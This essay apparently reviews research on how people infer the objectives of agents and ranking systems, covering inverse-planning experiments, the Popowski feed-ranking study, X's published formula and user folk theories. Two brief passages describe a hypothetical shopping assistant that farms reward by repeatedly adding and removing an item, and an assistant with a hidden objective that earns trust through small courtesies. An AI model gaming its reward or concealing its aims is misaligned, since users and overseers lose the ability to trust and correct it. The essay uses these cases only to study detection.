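Users who misjudge how strongly a feed would favor sponsors can wrongly conclude that it doesn't favor them. Suppose a feed promotes sponsors discreetly, and 27 of the first 100 top items are sponsored. A user who expects a proportion of 0.6 under the sponsor hypothesis counts each of the other 73 items as evidence against it, since an unsponsored item is only half as likely under that version of the hypothesis as it would be if the feed didn't promote sponsors. After all 100 items, this user gives the hypothesis a probability of less than one in a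 billion. A user who correctly expects 0.27 reaches a probability of only 0.31, because a modest bias is hard to detect even for someone who makes no mistakes in reasoning.

The calculation also makes two assumptions that are easy to overlook. First, it treats the three sightings as independent, but if one advertiser bought the top position for the whole afternoon, the three are closer to a single sighting. Second, it assumes that the true objective is among those the user has thought of. If the feed is promoting the platform's own shows and the user has never considered that, no number of observations will lead them to it.

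### Helping and hindering

With an assistant, people mostly want to know whether it is working for them. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to this kind of question by giving one agent a reward that depends on another agent's reward:

reward of the large agent = ρ × (expected reward of the small agent) − cost of the large agent's action

The large agent helps the small one if ρ is positive and hinders it if ρ is negative. An observer watching both agents move has to infer the small agent's goal and, at the same time, whether the large agent is helping or hindering it.

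Twenty adults watched 96 clips of two such agents in a maze that contained a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. They judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with their judgments, compared with 0.77 for an alternative based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. The alternative was about as good at recognizing that the large agent had a social goal, but much worse at telling help from hindrance (0.44 compared with 0.73). When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the scenarios in which no boulder moved, its correlation in the others was only 0.42. People recognized both pushing an agent toward the flower and clearing a boulder from its path as help, even though the two look quite different.

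In one scenario, people's judgments differed from the model's. The small agent was already next to the room with the flower when the large agent came up, pushed it one step closer and left for the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because the small agent hardly needed the push and a helper could have saved itself the effort. If people give similar credit to an assistant for small courtesies, an assistant with a hidden objective could earn trust with little effort.

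Experiments that show agents as dots in a maze leave out much of what people know about each other. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a body and simulates gravity. In one of its block-building tasks, the easiest way to reach the target arrangement is to pull out a red block so that the blocks it supported fall into place. An observer who ignored gravity would find this move pointless. In the first experiment, 60 people inferred goals and actions from such scenes. Across that and further experiments, the model with gravity matched people's judgments better than a version without it, several rules of thumb and an older OpenAI model that can interpret images. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds that when people do things together, a model must also represent their relationship to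 explain what observers infer about their goals and how burdensome their actions are. For example, people would interpret a 4 a.m. lift to the airport differently depending on whether the driver is the passenger's brother or a stranger.

When people watch other people, they can draw on a lifetime of experience with bodies, gravity and friendships, but they have nothing comparable to help them understand a ranking system.

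### How often people are right

To measure accuracy, researchers need agents whose goal they know. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, used recordings of people dragging simulated balls around on a touchscreen. Each player had been trying to find out either which of two balls was heavier or whether the two attracted or repelled each other. The researchers showed 16 clips of 45 seconds each to 110 adults, asked whether the player was testing for mass or for force, and paid ten cents for each correct answer.

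Observers correctly judged whether a player was testing for force or mass 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 67.2% of the players testing for force but only 53.4% of those testing for mass, barely better than chance. The 67.2% overstates how well they recognized force tests, because they tended to answer "force" in general. They gave that answer for 67% of the force clips and 47% of the mass clips, a difference of only about 20 percentage points.

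Observers did better when the player's actions had revealed a lot about the property in question (66.4%) than when they had revealed little (54.3%). They were also more likely to answer "mass" when the clip left the force unclear, which suggests that they judged what the player wanted to know partly by what the clip happened to show. In the mass clips where the balls attracted each other and ball A was heavier, only 33.2% of answers were correct, well below chance. People who find a feed infuriating and conclude that somebody designed it to infuriate them may similarly be inferring an intention from a visible effect.

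People do better if the goal is a simple preference. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), 150 adults collected colored gems worth different numbers of points. They first watched two simulated agents, one of which had the same point values as they did. In the next levels, 72 of them could no longer see where the gems were, only which way each agent went. Of these, 87.5% followed the agent that shared their point values. When all the gems were new and participants didn't know their worth, 69% and then 76% still followed that agent.

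The other 78 participants had to judge by association. They watched two new agents and the two original agents choose among new gems, and could notice that each new agent agreed with one of the originals. In the first test after that, 66% followed the new agent that shared their values. In the second, 53% did, which is no better than chance, possibly because some participants were curious about the gem they hadn't tried.

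The task was fairly easy because the agents never erred and had only two possible sets of values between them. It was also right to trust a proven agent with unfamiliar gems, because Taylor-Davies and colleagues had given each agent a fixed set of values for every gem. Users of real systems can't count on this consistency. A feed that recommends music very well may rank news for somebody else's benefit, and a user who trusts the news ranking because the music recommendations are good will be slow to notice.

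A simulated self-driving car is closer to the optimizers people use. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, gave the car a reward function that weighs keeping its distance from another car against accelerating, changing speed, turning and falling short of its destination. People watched examples of its driving. Then, for each of six new traffic situations, they picked which of four paths best matched the car's style and rated their confidence in each path from 1 to 7. They gained points equal to their confidence rating if they chose correctly and lost the same number if they didn't. The main experiment recruited 191 people online and kept 161 after an attention check.

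One group saw only a single example, which was enough for a perfect reasoner to rule out every other reward function the researchers were considering. People learned significantly less from it than from a set of examples chosen on the assumption that they can't distinguish between paths that look alike. People can therefore fail to identify an objective even when the examples they have seen contain enough information to do so.

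People's scores depended on which examples they saw rather than how many. The correlation between the number of examples and the score was just 0.03. The car could merge in front of another car or brake and merge behind it, depending on the situation. People who had seen only one of these maneuvers were worse at recognizing when the car would do the other than people who had seen neither. They seem to have concluded that the car always merges the same way. When Huang and colleagues counted examples of the right maneuver as helpful and these one-sided examples as harmful, the resulting measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the scores.

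They then made sure that people saw every maneuver at least once. The best combination of methods beat a random selection of examples, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and they hadn't corrected for testing several hypotheses. The finding about one-sided examples is more useful here. A customer who has always shopped from the normal catalog is like someone who has only seen the car merge in front. Long experience with the shop's assistant may make them both more confident and more often wrong about what it will do during a sale.

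### Telling people the reward

When a reward function is hard to infer, an operator could state it instead. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compares many ways of explaining an agent's reward function to people, and finds that stating it directly works well whether the function is simple or complex. But people understood less and had to work harder as the number of features in the function grew, and they also had to work harder when given all or nearly all of the information.

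Abstractions were a good compromise for complex functions. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe them as hand-crafted groupings of related features. For the simulated car, an abstraction might combine distance and braking into "caution". In the 2022 experiments, abstractions supported understanding better than every other method except direct statement, and they reduced effort in complex settings. So a user might learn more from a sentence like "replies count for much more than likes" than from a complete table of weights. The drawback is that the operator chooses the groupings, and a hidden objective could go unnoticed in one of them.

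Some evidence also suggests that identification and prediction are partly separate abilities. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward function matches an agent's, and tested them on people. A factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, indicated two components: how closely the person's features and weights resembled the agent's, and how closely the behavior the person derived from a given reward function resembled the agent's.

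Even specialists find it hard to predict behavior from a reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points per trip, so it scores higher than a car that stays parked, even though the crash penalty makes the function look cautious.

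In one study, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning chose reward functions that they thought would produce good behavior in a small test environment. In one condition they saw only the reward functions, and in the other they also saw a score for how closely each function's ranking of possible outcomes matched a person's ranking. The score raised their success rate by 41%. The sample was small, but the participants were professionals reading the actual formula, which almost no users of a feed will do.

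### When the agent is a machine

The experiments on inferring goals gave observers help that users of a product don't get. Baker and colleagues told people that the dots were intelligent and gave them three goals to choose from, and Droop and Bramley gave their participants two. A user wondering what a feed optimizes for has to come up with the possible objectives alone and decide how competent the system is.

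People's assumptions about an agent's competence may depend on how it is described to them. In the second maze experiment, the instructions said that the scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". The β that best fitted people's answers fell from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5, which means they treated the aliens as much more erratic. The second task was also harder, so the wording may not fully explain the drop. An operator that apologizes for its assistant's "occasional errors" could similarly lead customers to attribute an overpriced kettle to incompetence.

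People also tend to give machines human motives. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that adults see mental states in moving shapes even when experimenters instruct them not to. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through the holes. Of the 264 statements the researchers collected, 23 were about the program's goals, and some of these described goals it didn't have. One was that the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function contained nothing about safety.

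That inference is wrong about the objective but understandable given the behavior. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so a program rewarded only for reaching the exit will also learn to avoid holes. A choice between a short path beside the holes and a long detour away from them could reveal the difference. A program rewarded for safety itself might take the detour, whereas one rewarded only for reaching the exit would gain nothing from it if it never slipped.

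The interviews may have encouraged people to describe the agent as human-like, because the character was an elf and one question was about what was going on in the agent's "brain". So Hilpert and colleagues repeated the study with 34 people, two tasks and plainer robots, one of which was a cone that cleaned a room. The 816 answers again fitted the categories from the interviews, including goals and deliberate decisions. But this time the questionnaire included a direct question about the robot's goals, so the study can't show how readily people would have mentioned goals unprompted.

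They also describe earlier research in which people trained an agent by rewarding it. The trainers mistakenly used rewards as messages, as if the agent would understand what they meant by praise, when it responded only to the reward itself. Some of them created cycles in which the agent could earn more reward by repeating itself, like the shopping assistant that collects points by repeatedly putting a kettle in the basket and taking it out.

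People can also infer a commercial system's objective from the motives of the company that owns it. A user who doesn't believe the feed wants anything may still reason that the company wants money, that sponsors pay it, and that the feed therefore promotes sponsors. In Bayes' rule, this reasoning changes the prior. Suppose the user in the earlier example learns that advertising pays for the whole app, and raises the prior of the sponsor hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.3. After three sponsored items in a row, the probability of that hypothesis is now 0.92 instead of 0.75.

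Taking an adviser's interests into account is sensible. Taylor-Davies and colleagues describe an experiment by Diaconescu and colleagues in which participants received advice from someone who had a reason either to help or to mislead them. The more participants believed the adviser wanted to help, the more they followed the advice. But they could learn from the results whether the advice had been good, which a user who is suspicious of a feed often cannot do.

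The owner's motive is also a poor guide to the formula. A shop that wants to make money could tell its assistant to push the house brand, to push whatever has the highest margin, or to give honest advice so that customers come back. A customer who knows only that the shop wants profit can't tell which instruction it gave.

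## How well people recover a ranking rule from a feed

People who guess what a feed promotes can rarely check whether they're right, because they can't look up the ranking formula. Popowski and colleagues could check people's guesses because they wrote the 25 ranking rules in their experiment themselves. They asked 1,250 people to each work out one rule from the feed it produced. They preregistered their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data.

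### What the participants did

All the posts were about politics and came from the home feeds of many Twitter/X users. Each post showed its text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views. Some ranking rules were simple, such as putting the most-liked posts first. Others used a language model to rate the text, and a few were deliberately odd, such as ranking posts by how many of their punctuation marks were commas.

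For each rule, about 50 people started with a feed of 12 posts, which they studied for at least a minute, and could add eight more posts at a time. Half the posts came from the top eighth of the ranking and half from the bottom eighth. A banner halfway down marked the posts below it as ones users would probably never see in a normal feed.

Participants next answered ten practice questions. In each, they saw one post from the top eighth and one from the bottom eighth, and chose which the algorithm would rank higher. They learned after each answer whether they were right, and could go back to look at the feed. They then answered 30 more questions of the same kind without feedback, and described in their own words what they thought the algorithm did. They earned $5, plus ten cents for every correct answer beyond the 15 they could expect from guessing.

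The 30 questions measured prediction, and the descriptions measured identification. The experiment didn't test detection, because participants had no stated objective to compare the feed with.

### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can predict an algorithm's behavior if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the concept behind it readily comes to mind when someone looks at the results. It is compact if the person can think of that concept as a single idea. "Engagement" can be compact even though it covers likes, views and retweets, because many people already group these together. An algorithm is aligned if it applies the concept the way the person would.

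A feed that puts the most hateful posts first is "aligned" in Popowski and colleagues' sense as long as its ranking matches its users' judgments of which posts are most hateful. This differs from AI alignment, which is about whether an AI system pursues the goals people intend.

| Rule | Condition it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes first | None | Every post shows its likes, and nobody disputes which number is larger |
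| Most first-person pronouns first | Available | Few people think of counting "I" and "we" |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Compact | The numbers are visible, but the combination isn't a familiar idea |
| Most likes first, with some posts swapped at random | Aligned | Someone who knows the rule still gets the swapped posts wrong |

The three conditions do not depend on how technically complex a rule is. A rule that ranked posts by severe toxicity met all three, even though it used a deep learning model that real platforms use for moderation. The pronoun rule only requires counting, but it did not meet all three.

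The rules that met every condition were likes, severe toxicity, recency, writing quality and how factual a post sounded. The other 20 failed at least one. The researchers classified the rules by their own judgment and treated each condition as either met or not met, although they acknowledge that real algorithms fall on a spectrum.

### Predicting the rule and naming it

Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when the rule met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would have given 50%. Even on the hardest of the five rules that met the conditions, average accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 61.6% on the easiest of the other 20.

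Accuracy was nearly as low for rules that failed only one condition as for rules that failed all three. The statistical model's coefficients imply an accuracy of roughly 58% for rules that failed only availability or only alignment, 53% for rules that failed only compactness, and 48% for rules that failed all three.

Far fewer people could describe the rule. Two of the researchers compared every description with the actual algorithm and found 133 that matched it strongly or completely. Of these, 125 came from people who had seen one of the five predictable rules. The paper reports that 125 is 61% of the people who saw those rules, but there were about 250 of them, so the figure should be about half. Of the roughly 1,000 people who saw one of the other rules, only eight described it well.

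People had trouble thinking of the right rule and sticking with it, but those who found it had little trouble applying it. Those whose description matched the rule completely got 97.5% of the predictions right, and those with a strong match got 90%. People whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%.

At least one participant had the right idea and dropped it. The algorithm ranked factual posts above opinions, but the researchers had swapped some posts at random. The participant first thought the feed was "ranked by news versus opinion" but then "had no idea". Random swaps look like counterexamples to someone testing a theory, and they don't show how far apart the scores are, unlike the mistakes of Skalse and colleagues' slightly erratic agent. On a real feed, an ad placement that moves a post could have the same effect.

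### Right predictions from wrong theories

A user who sees only posts that rank the same way by likes and by viewing time can't tell which of the two the feed uses. Popowski and colleagues measured how common such overlaps were in their own material by counting how often two rules put the same post first.

| Actual rule | Rule someone might mistake it for | Pairs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
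| Most likes | Most replies, retweets or views | 100% |
| Best writing | Least toxic | 85% |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Retweets | 82% |
| Most factual | Least toxic | 77% |
| Most recent | Most right-wing | 72% |
| Best writing | Most left-wing | 71% |

Each of these pairs has one post from the top of the actual ranking and one from the bottom. Agreement would probably be lower for posts ranked closer together.

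If the feed ranks posts by writing quality but a participant thinks it hides toxic posts, applying that theory perfectly will give the right answer about 85% of the time, which is as good as the average for the predictable rules. Practice won't reliably correct them, because there is about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that all ten practice questions fit their theory. Someone who thinks the likes feed ranks by replies would never discover the mistake by practicing on pairs like these.

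One hundred participants, about 8%, got at least 80% of their predictions right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the actual rule. Luck can't explain this, because only about one in 1,400 people guessing would get 24 or more of the 30 questions right. One woman, whose feed ranked posts by the ratio of likes, retweets and views, usually put the shorter post first and scored 87%. Two people whose feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns had nearly perfect scores because they marked down posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

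Good predictions are weak evidence that someone has identified the objective, because almost as many people predicted well with a wrong theory as described the rule well.

Most people with a wrong theory were not this lucky, because an overlap helps only those who happen to choose the overlapping feature. In the ratio condition, people could have scored about 82% using retweets to rank, but the average score was no higher than about 60%.

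An earlier version of the study gives more direct evidence that overlaps were responsible. In it, people predicted a rule that divided likes by views better than the theory allowed. Many of them had described theories of their own that didn't involve this ratio, and simulations showed that those theories could account for the high scores. When the researchers ran another study with posts where the participants' theories no longer overlapped with the rule, accuracy fell.

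Overlaps can also make a feed look partisan when its ranking ignores partisan leaning. In this set of posts, showing the newest first produced much the same order as favoring the right, and ranking by writing quality resembled favoring the left. Across the experiment, 17% of participants thought partisan leaning affected the ranking when it didn't. Some of them may have noticed a real pattern in the posts and wrongly concluded that it was deliberate.

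### Engagement as the default explanation

The most common mistake was thinking that the rule used engagement. Among participants whose rule had nothing to do with engagement, 44% thought it involved likes, replies or similar numbers. Another common mistake was thinking that posting time mattered, which 19% did when it played no part.

This makes "it's all about engagement" a fairly uninformative answer. Even if everyone who saw a feed ranked by engagement gave that answer, it would be only about 2.3 times (1/0.44) as likely for such a feed as for one that ignores engagement. An observer who first thought the two kinds of feed equally likely could be at most 69% confident that the feed was ranked by engagement after hearing one person say so.

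The 44% may be inflated, because the instructions told participants to look at "engagement and time posted," among other things, and every post displayed its engagement counts. But users of real feeds also get hints, since they see like counts and many have heard that platforms want engagement.

Participants generally preferred simple theories. Just over half (652) named a single feature, 339 named two and 130 named three. More than 50 people described adding another feature, rather than starting again, when a practice question contradicted their theory. One began with the date, added replies, retweets and likes after getting some answers wrong, and then wondered whether political content mattered too.

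Such lists rarely specify how the features combine. If someone's theory is that a feed "has something to do with" dates, likes and politics, almost any order of posts is consistent with it, so they rarely have to give it up. Popowski and colleagues suspect that this vagueness makes people overconfident. It also makes such theories nearly useless for detecting a hidden objective, because a theory that fits almost any feed can rarely show that a feed has changed or is ranking posts improperly.

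### What would differ on a real feed

Several parts of the experiment probably made the task easier than understanding a real feed:

- Participants saw posts that the algorithm had ranked near the bottom, which real users almost never do.
- The test questions compared posts from opposite ends of the ranking. Predicting which of two posts near the top comes first would be harder.
- Participants knew that there was a rule to find, were motivated to find it and got feedback on ten predictions.
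- All the posts were political, so differences in tone or quality stood out more than they would between a recipe and a football result.
- The rule stayed the same throughout.

The short exposure probably had the opposite effect. Real users have months to form a theory and can compare notes with others. But the extra time may help less than expected if nobody tells them when they are wrong. In the driving experiment by Huang and colleagues, the number of examples people saw had almost no relation to how well they predicted the car's behavior.

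The effect of personalization is harder to guess. None of the 25 rules depended on the viewer, but most large feeds do. Popowski and colleagues suggest that a theory like "it picks what I like" might be available and aligned, since people know their own tastes. But the study described by Stanford HAI found that X's feed tends to amplify posts at odds with users' values. People who take "like" to mean "approve of" may therefore predict that feed badly, while those who take it to mean "can't resist answering" may do quite well.

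The 54% figure also depends on which rules the researchers chose, and it isn't an estimate for real feeds. Few of the 20 rules resemble anything a platform would use. One ranked posts by the share of odd digits in their engagement numbers, and the average might have been higher with fewer rules like it. Several others included random swaps, which nobody could have predicted even with full knowledge of the rule, so part of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable.

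There is another reason to be careful with the claim that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets all three conditions. The researchers left the likes-divided-by-views rule out of the final study, partly because it overlapped so much with other features. That was reasonable for testing whether people understand a rule, but features often overlap in real feeds, so people may predict some feeds well even when their algorithms don't meet the conditions. The evidence that people can predict algorithms that meet all three conditions is stronger, since this held for all five such algorithms.

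### The three conditions applied to X

X's formula is a useful test case because it is public and has many parts. It uses about sixty weighted predictions, according to JOPR, followed by five further adjustments.

Readers easily think of engagement as part of the ranking formula, but they can't see many of the actions that count. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the August code, lists a weight of 20 for copying a post's link, −58.8 for muting its author and −234 for reporting the post. Readers can't see the system's estimate of how likely they are to do any of these things. Even the visible numbers can mislead, because the weights don't apply to the totals displayed under the post.

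It isn't very compact either. A user might sum up the sixty predictions as "posts I'm likely to react to", but the adjustments don't fit that summary. JOPR describes one that can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place. Another penalizes posts that are too similar to each other. Popowski and colleagues expect an algorithm to become less compact as it gains parts unrelated to engagement.

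Whether it is aligned depends on what the user means by engagement. JOPR also reports that an original post can get a reply weight of 20 instead of the usual 5 if its author and the user follow each other. Suppose a user's feed has two candidates, a stranger's joke and a mutual follower's question. The probabilities and like counts here are invented, and the scores include only likes, replies and the 25% deduction for strangers' posts.

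| Post | Likes displayed | Chance this user likes it | Chance this user replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's joke | 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.02 | (0.5 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.02) × 0.75 = 0.225 |
| Friend's question | 12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.08 = 1.65 |

A user who thinks the feed promotes popular posts would expect the joke to come first, but the feed ranks the question well above it. Someone who thinks the feed promotes posts they would reply to would predict this order correctly. Both would say that the feed is about engagement. Popowski and colleagues see the same problem with engagement feeds in general, where people know the concept but not the particular mix that a platform uses.

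Taken literally, their theory predicts that people would do little better than guessing on X. The overlaps suggest that people could do better than that, since "posts I would answer" might agree with the full formula often enough to be a good shortcut. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with X's own formula. Keith Coleman, X's VP of Product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker themselves, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But the trained model X has released is a miniature, so its predictions may differ from those behind the real feed.

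Even a shortcut that works may stop working. Mick reports that by December, X had raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708 and introduced labels for posts that push people to reply. X says in its description of the label that predicted replies no longer count toward such a post's ranking. One of the switches involved is missing from the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the change is live. If it is, "posts I would answer" has become a worse guide to the feed, particularly for users who find such posts hard to ignore.

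## What users of real recommender systems believe and how often they are right

Popowski and colleagues told their participants that an algorithm had ranked the posts. Users of real feeds have to find this out for themselves, and for years many didn't. Eslami and colleagues (2015) asked 40 Facebook users about their News Feed and found that only 37.5% knew an algorithm curated it. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers’ Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) recounts that some users who missed posts by their friends believed the friends had chosen to hide them. These users had noticed a real pattern in the feed, but they attributed it to their friends' motives because they didn't know about the algorithm.

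### What awareness surveys measure

Awareness seems to have grown since then, although the samples aren't comparable. In August 2020, the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin surveyed 1,010 American adults. As Tameez (2021) reported for Nieman Lab, 58% knew that an algorithm picks the stories Facebook shows people, while 22.6% thought journalists employed by Facebook did. Among respondents under 30, 68.9% knew about the algorithm, compared with 41.5% of those 60 or older.

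More people in the same survey knew that Facebook earns its revenue from advertising, including 83.9% of Democrats and 91.9% of Republicans. Some respondents therefore knew the company's motive but not that an algorithm chose their stories. If they suspected Facebook of promoting something, they may have attributed it to the company's editors. Similarly, 74.1% knew that two people can get different Google results for the same search, but only 53.1% knew that an algorithm determines the results.

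*The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries* (Chung and Wihbey, 2024) reports a survey in which people in four countries answered nine yes-or-no questions about Facebook and Twitter in 2021. The average number of correct answers was 6.12 in the United States, 6.05 in the United Kingdom, 5.70 in Mexico and 5.16 in South Korea. Someone who guessed every answer would average 4.5. A person who knew three answers and guessed the other six would score about as well as the average American, and one who knew a single answer and guessed the rest would come close to the South Korean average. Some respondents may have firmly believed wrong answers instead of guessing, in which case they knew more of the other answers than this comparison suggests.

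The surveys ask about quite different kinds of knowledge:

| Survey | Topic of the question | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Media Engagement | Who picks the stories on Facebook | The person knows that an algorithm exists |
| Center for Media Engagement | How Facebook makes money | The person knows the company's motive |
| Chung and Wihbey | Whether friends' actions affect the News Feed | The person knows one of the inputs |
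| Chung and Wihbey | Whether users can adjust their News Feed preferences | The person knows about a control |

None of Chung and Wihbey's nine questions is about what the feed promotes, so someone could answer all of them correctly and still believe that Facebook ranks posts purely for its users' benefit.

A newer survey, *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025), comes closer to asking about the objective. It surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 in May 2025. It added questions about the motivations behind algorithms to an existing scale of algorithmic awareness, which covers topics such as content filtering and automated decisions. Respondents averaged 3.99 on the five-point scale, but this average combines all the topics, so it doesn't show how much they knew about motivations.

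In Chung and Wihbey's survey, heavier users of feeds scored slightly higher on understanding them in three of the four countries. Among the young Americans surveyed in 2025, however, heavier users scored lower. Chung suggests that people who grew up with feeds may take them for granted. Both results are correlations, but they give little reason to think that using a feed for a long time is enough to learn how it works.

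### What users say the system wants

Researchers use the term folk theories for users' informal beliefs about how a system works and what it optimizes for. These include beliefs about inputs, such as "it uses my likes," and beliefs about the objective, such as "it wants me to stay." The same input can serve many objectives. Suppose three video apps all use likes. One uses them to find videos its users will be glad they watched, another to keep users in the app, and a third to work out which sponsored videos users will tolerate. A user could correctly believe that all three use likes and still not know which objective each one has.

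Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 people about services such as Amazon, YouTube, Netflix and Spotify. Most said the systems recommended items similar to those they had already watched, browsed or bought. Some added that the systems group people with similar tastes. When the researchers asked why some recommendations were irrelevant, participants mentioned accidental clicks, idle browsing and relatives who shared their account. These beliefs are all about inputs and are reasonable descriptions of how recommender systems generally work.

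Participants also had beliefs about the systems' objectives. One said that content from people who pay comes up first on Facebook. Another thought that irrelevant recommendations were marketing meant to get customers to buy more. A third reasoned from the business model that a subscription service like Netflix will try to make sure customers enjoy it, while a service that depends on advertising will favor whatever grabs users' attention, which may not be good for them.

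Reasoning from the owner's motive doesn't show exactly what an advertising-funded feed promotes. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that some platforms charge advertisers for the number of people who see an ad, but charging for actions such as clicking a link is more common. Depending on how it earns money, a platform may give more weight to keeping users around longer or to getting them to interact, and a user's belief that "it wants my attention" fits both.

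Ghori and colleagues concluded that users have an "intuitive and sophisticated understanding" of recommender systems, as did a follow-up, *Does the User Have A Theory of the Recommender?* (2022). This conclusion is generous because the interviews didn't test participants' beliefs against the systems they described, so someone could give a plausible account of Netflix that was wrong. The researchers also recruited participants on Reddit, and acknowledge that this group was probably more comfortable with technology than the average internet user.

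The interviewers asked directly about the system's goals and motivations, so the study can't show how often users think about them unprompted. *Making Sense of Algorithm* (Felaco, 2025) gives a better idea. Fifty Italian TikTok users aged 18 to 26 read short stories about other users and suggested explanations or advice. In one story, a woman finds her feed dull at first, but it gradually comes to match her interests. Most participants described how TikTok learns from what people watch and like. Only a few tried to explain the system's purpose. One of them thought TikTok recommends more of the same to keep users entertained and engaged. The stories invited practical advice, which may have drawn attention away from motives, but users aren't prompted to think about motives when they use TikTok normally either.

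Felaco's participants were also slow to suspect that TikTok was holding content back. One story was about a creator of LGBTQ+ videos who got few views although he followed the rules and made high-quality videos. Felaco meant it to illustrate shadow banning, in which a platform quietly limits who sees someone's posts. Only a small minority considered that an algorithm might be responsible. Others blamed the creator or the audience, and one said the quality was probably poor, even though the videos in the story were high-quality. People may be more suspicious when their own videos fail, but the responses to this hypothetical case show how easily observers can blame the people affected by a hidden rule for its effects.

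Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 YouTube users aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, none of whom had technical training. Sixteen knew about the recommendations beforehand. The participants mostly talked about inputs, such as the videos they had watched and their search terms. But a few held what Alvarado and colleagues call company policy beliefs. Three thought people could pay for a place in the recommendations. Another believed YouTube employed a team of psychologists to keep users on the platform and make as much profit as possible.

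Nobody mentioned how long users watch a video, although YouTube has said that it takes this into account. The participant who worried about psychologists may therefore have been roughly right about the objective but missed one of the main ways to measure it. Other participants knew that their watch history mattered but didn't say what YouTube used it for. Users can know one of the system's inputs without knowing its objective, and vice versa.

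Video creators seem to picture the system's motives more vividly than viewers do. Alvarado and colleagues describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which YouTube creators saw the algorithm as one of three characters: an agent who finds them work, a gatekeeper they have to bribe, or a drug dealer who keeps viewers addicted. Creators have a financial reason to study the system and, unlike viewers, can see which of their videos fail. But the algorithm can't be all three characters equally, so at least some creators must have misjudged it.

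### Beliefs that researchers have checked

Beliefs about inputs are easier to check than beliefs about objectives:

| Belief | What it is about | One way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "It uses my likes" | An input | Give two accounts the same history, have only one of them like videos, and compare their feeds |
| "People can buy a place" | Company policy | Find out what the company sells and whether paid items carry a label |
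| "It wants me to stay" | The objective | Read the ranking formula, or test whether the feed favors videos that hold users' attention but that they later regret watching |

*Trick and Please* (Klug, Qin, Evans and Kaufman, 2021) reports one of the few direct checks of users' beliefs. Interviews with 28 TikTok users revealed three common assumptions about what makes a video trend: engagement, posting time and hashtags. The paper then tested these on 300,617 videos. The first two assumptions held. Videos with more likes, comments and shares were more likely to trend, and so were videos posted at certain times. Adding popular hashtags such as #fyp ("For You page") made no significant difference.

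The belief that hashtags like #fyp get videos recommended is an understandable mistake. Tubefilter's *TikTok Creators And Their Fans Are Trying To Crack Its Recommendation Algorithm* repeats VICE magazine's explanation that so many creators use these hashtags that videos with them inevitably appear in people's feeds. Suppose 60% of all videos carry #fyp and the tag does nothing. About 60% of the videos in a typical feed will then carry it, and viewers may conclude that it works. To see that it doesn't, they would have to know that 60% of unsuccessful videos carry it too, but those videos don't appear in their feeds.

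The support for the other two assumptions is weaker than it sounds. Engagement may help a video trend, but a trending video also reaches more people and so collects more likes. Creators who post at popular times may also be more experienced. The correlations fit what users believed, but only an experiment could establish that TikTok rewards engagement or posting at popular times.

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, tested viewers' belief that liking or sharing a video immediately brings more like it to their feeds. For the study, 100 people donated their TikTok histories. An AI model that can interpret video turned each of 2.65 million videos into a list of 100 numbers, and the distance between two lists measured how different the videos were. Two gaming videos were about 28 apart, while a gaming video and one from a musical event were about 57 apart.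 To check the groupings based on these numbers, the researchers interviewed 22 people and showed them one set of videos from a single group and another from different groups. The interviewees picked the single-group set as more similar 85% of the time.

Across about 83,000 likes, the ten videos before a like were closer to the liked video than the ten after it, by an average of 4.6. The opposite should have happened if the belief were right. With 100 videos on each side, the difference shrank to 0.35. Shares showed the same pattern.

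Masood and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that likes and shares have very little influence on later recommendations. As they suggest, people may be more likely to like a video after seeing several similar ones. Suppose cat videos normally make up two in ten of someone's recommendations, but the person likes one during a run in which they make up six in ten. If the like raises the number of cat videos in the next ten from two to three, it has had an effect, even though there are still fewer than before the like. TikTok's website also loads 5 to 11 videos at a time, so the system may have chosen some of the next videos before the user liked or shared one.

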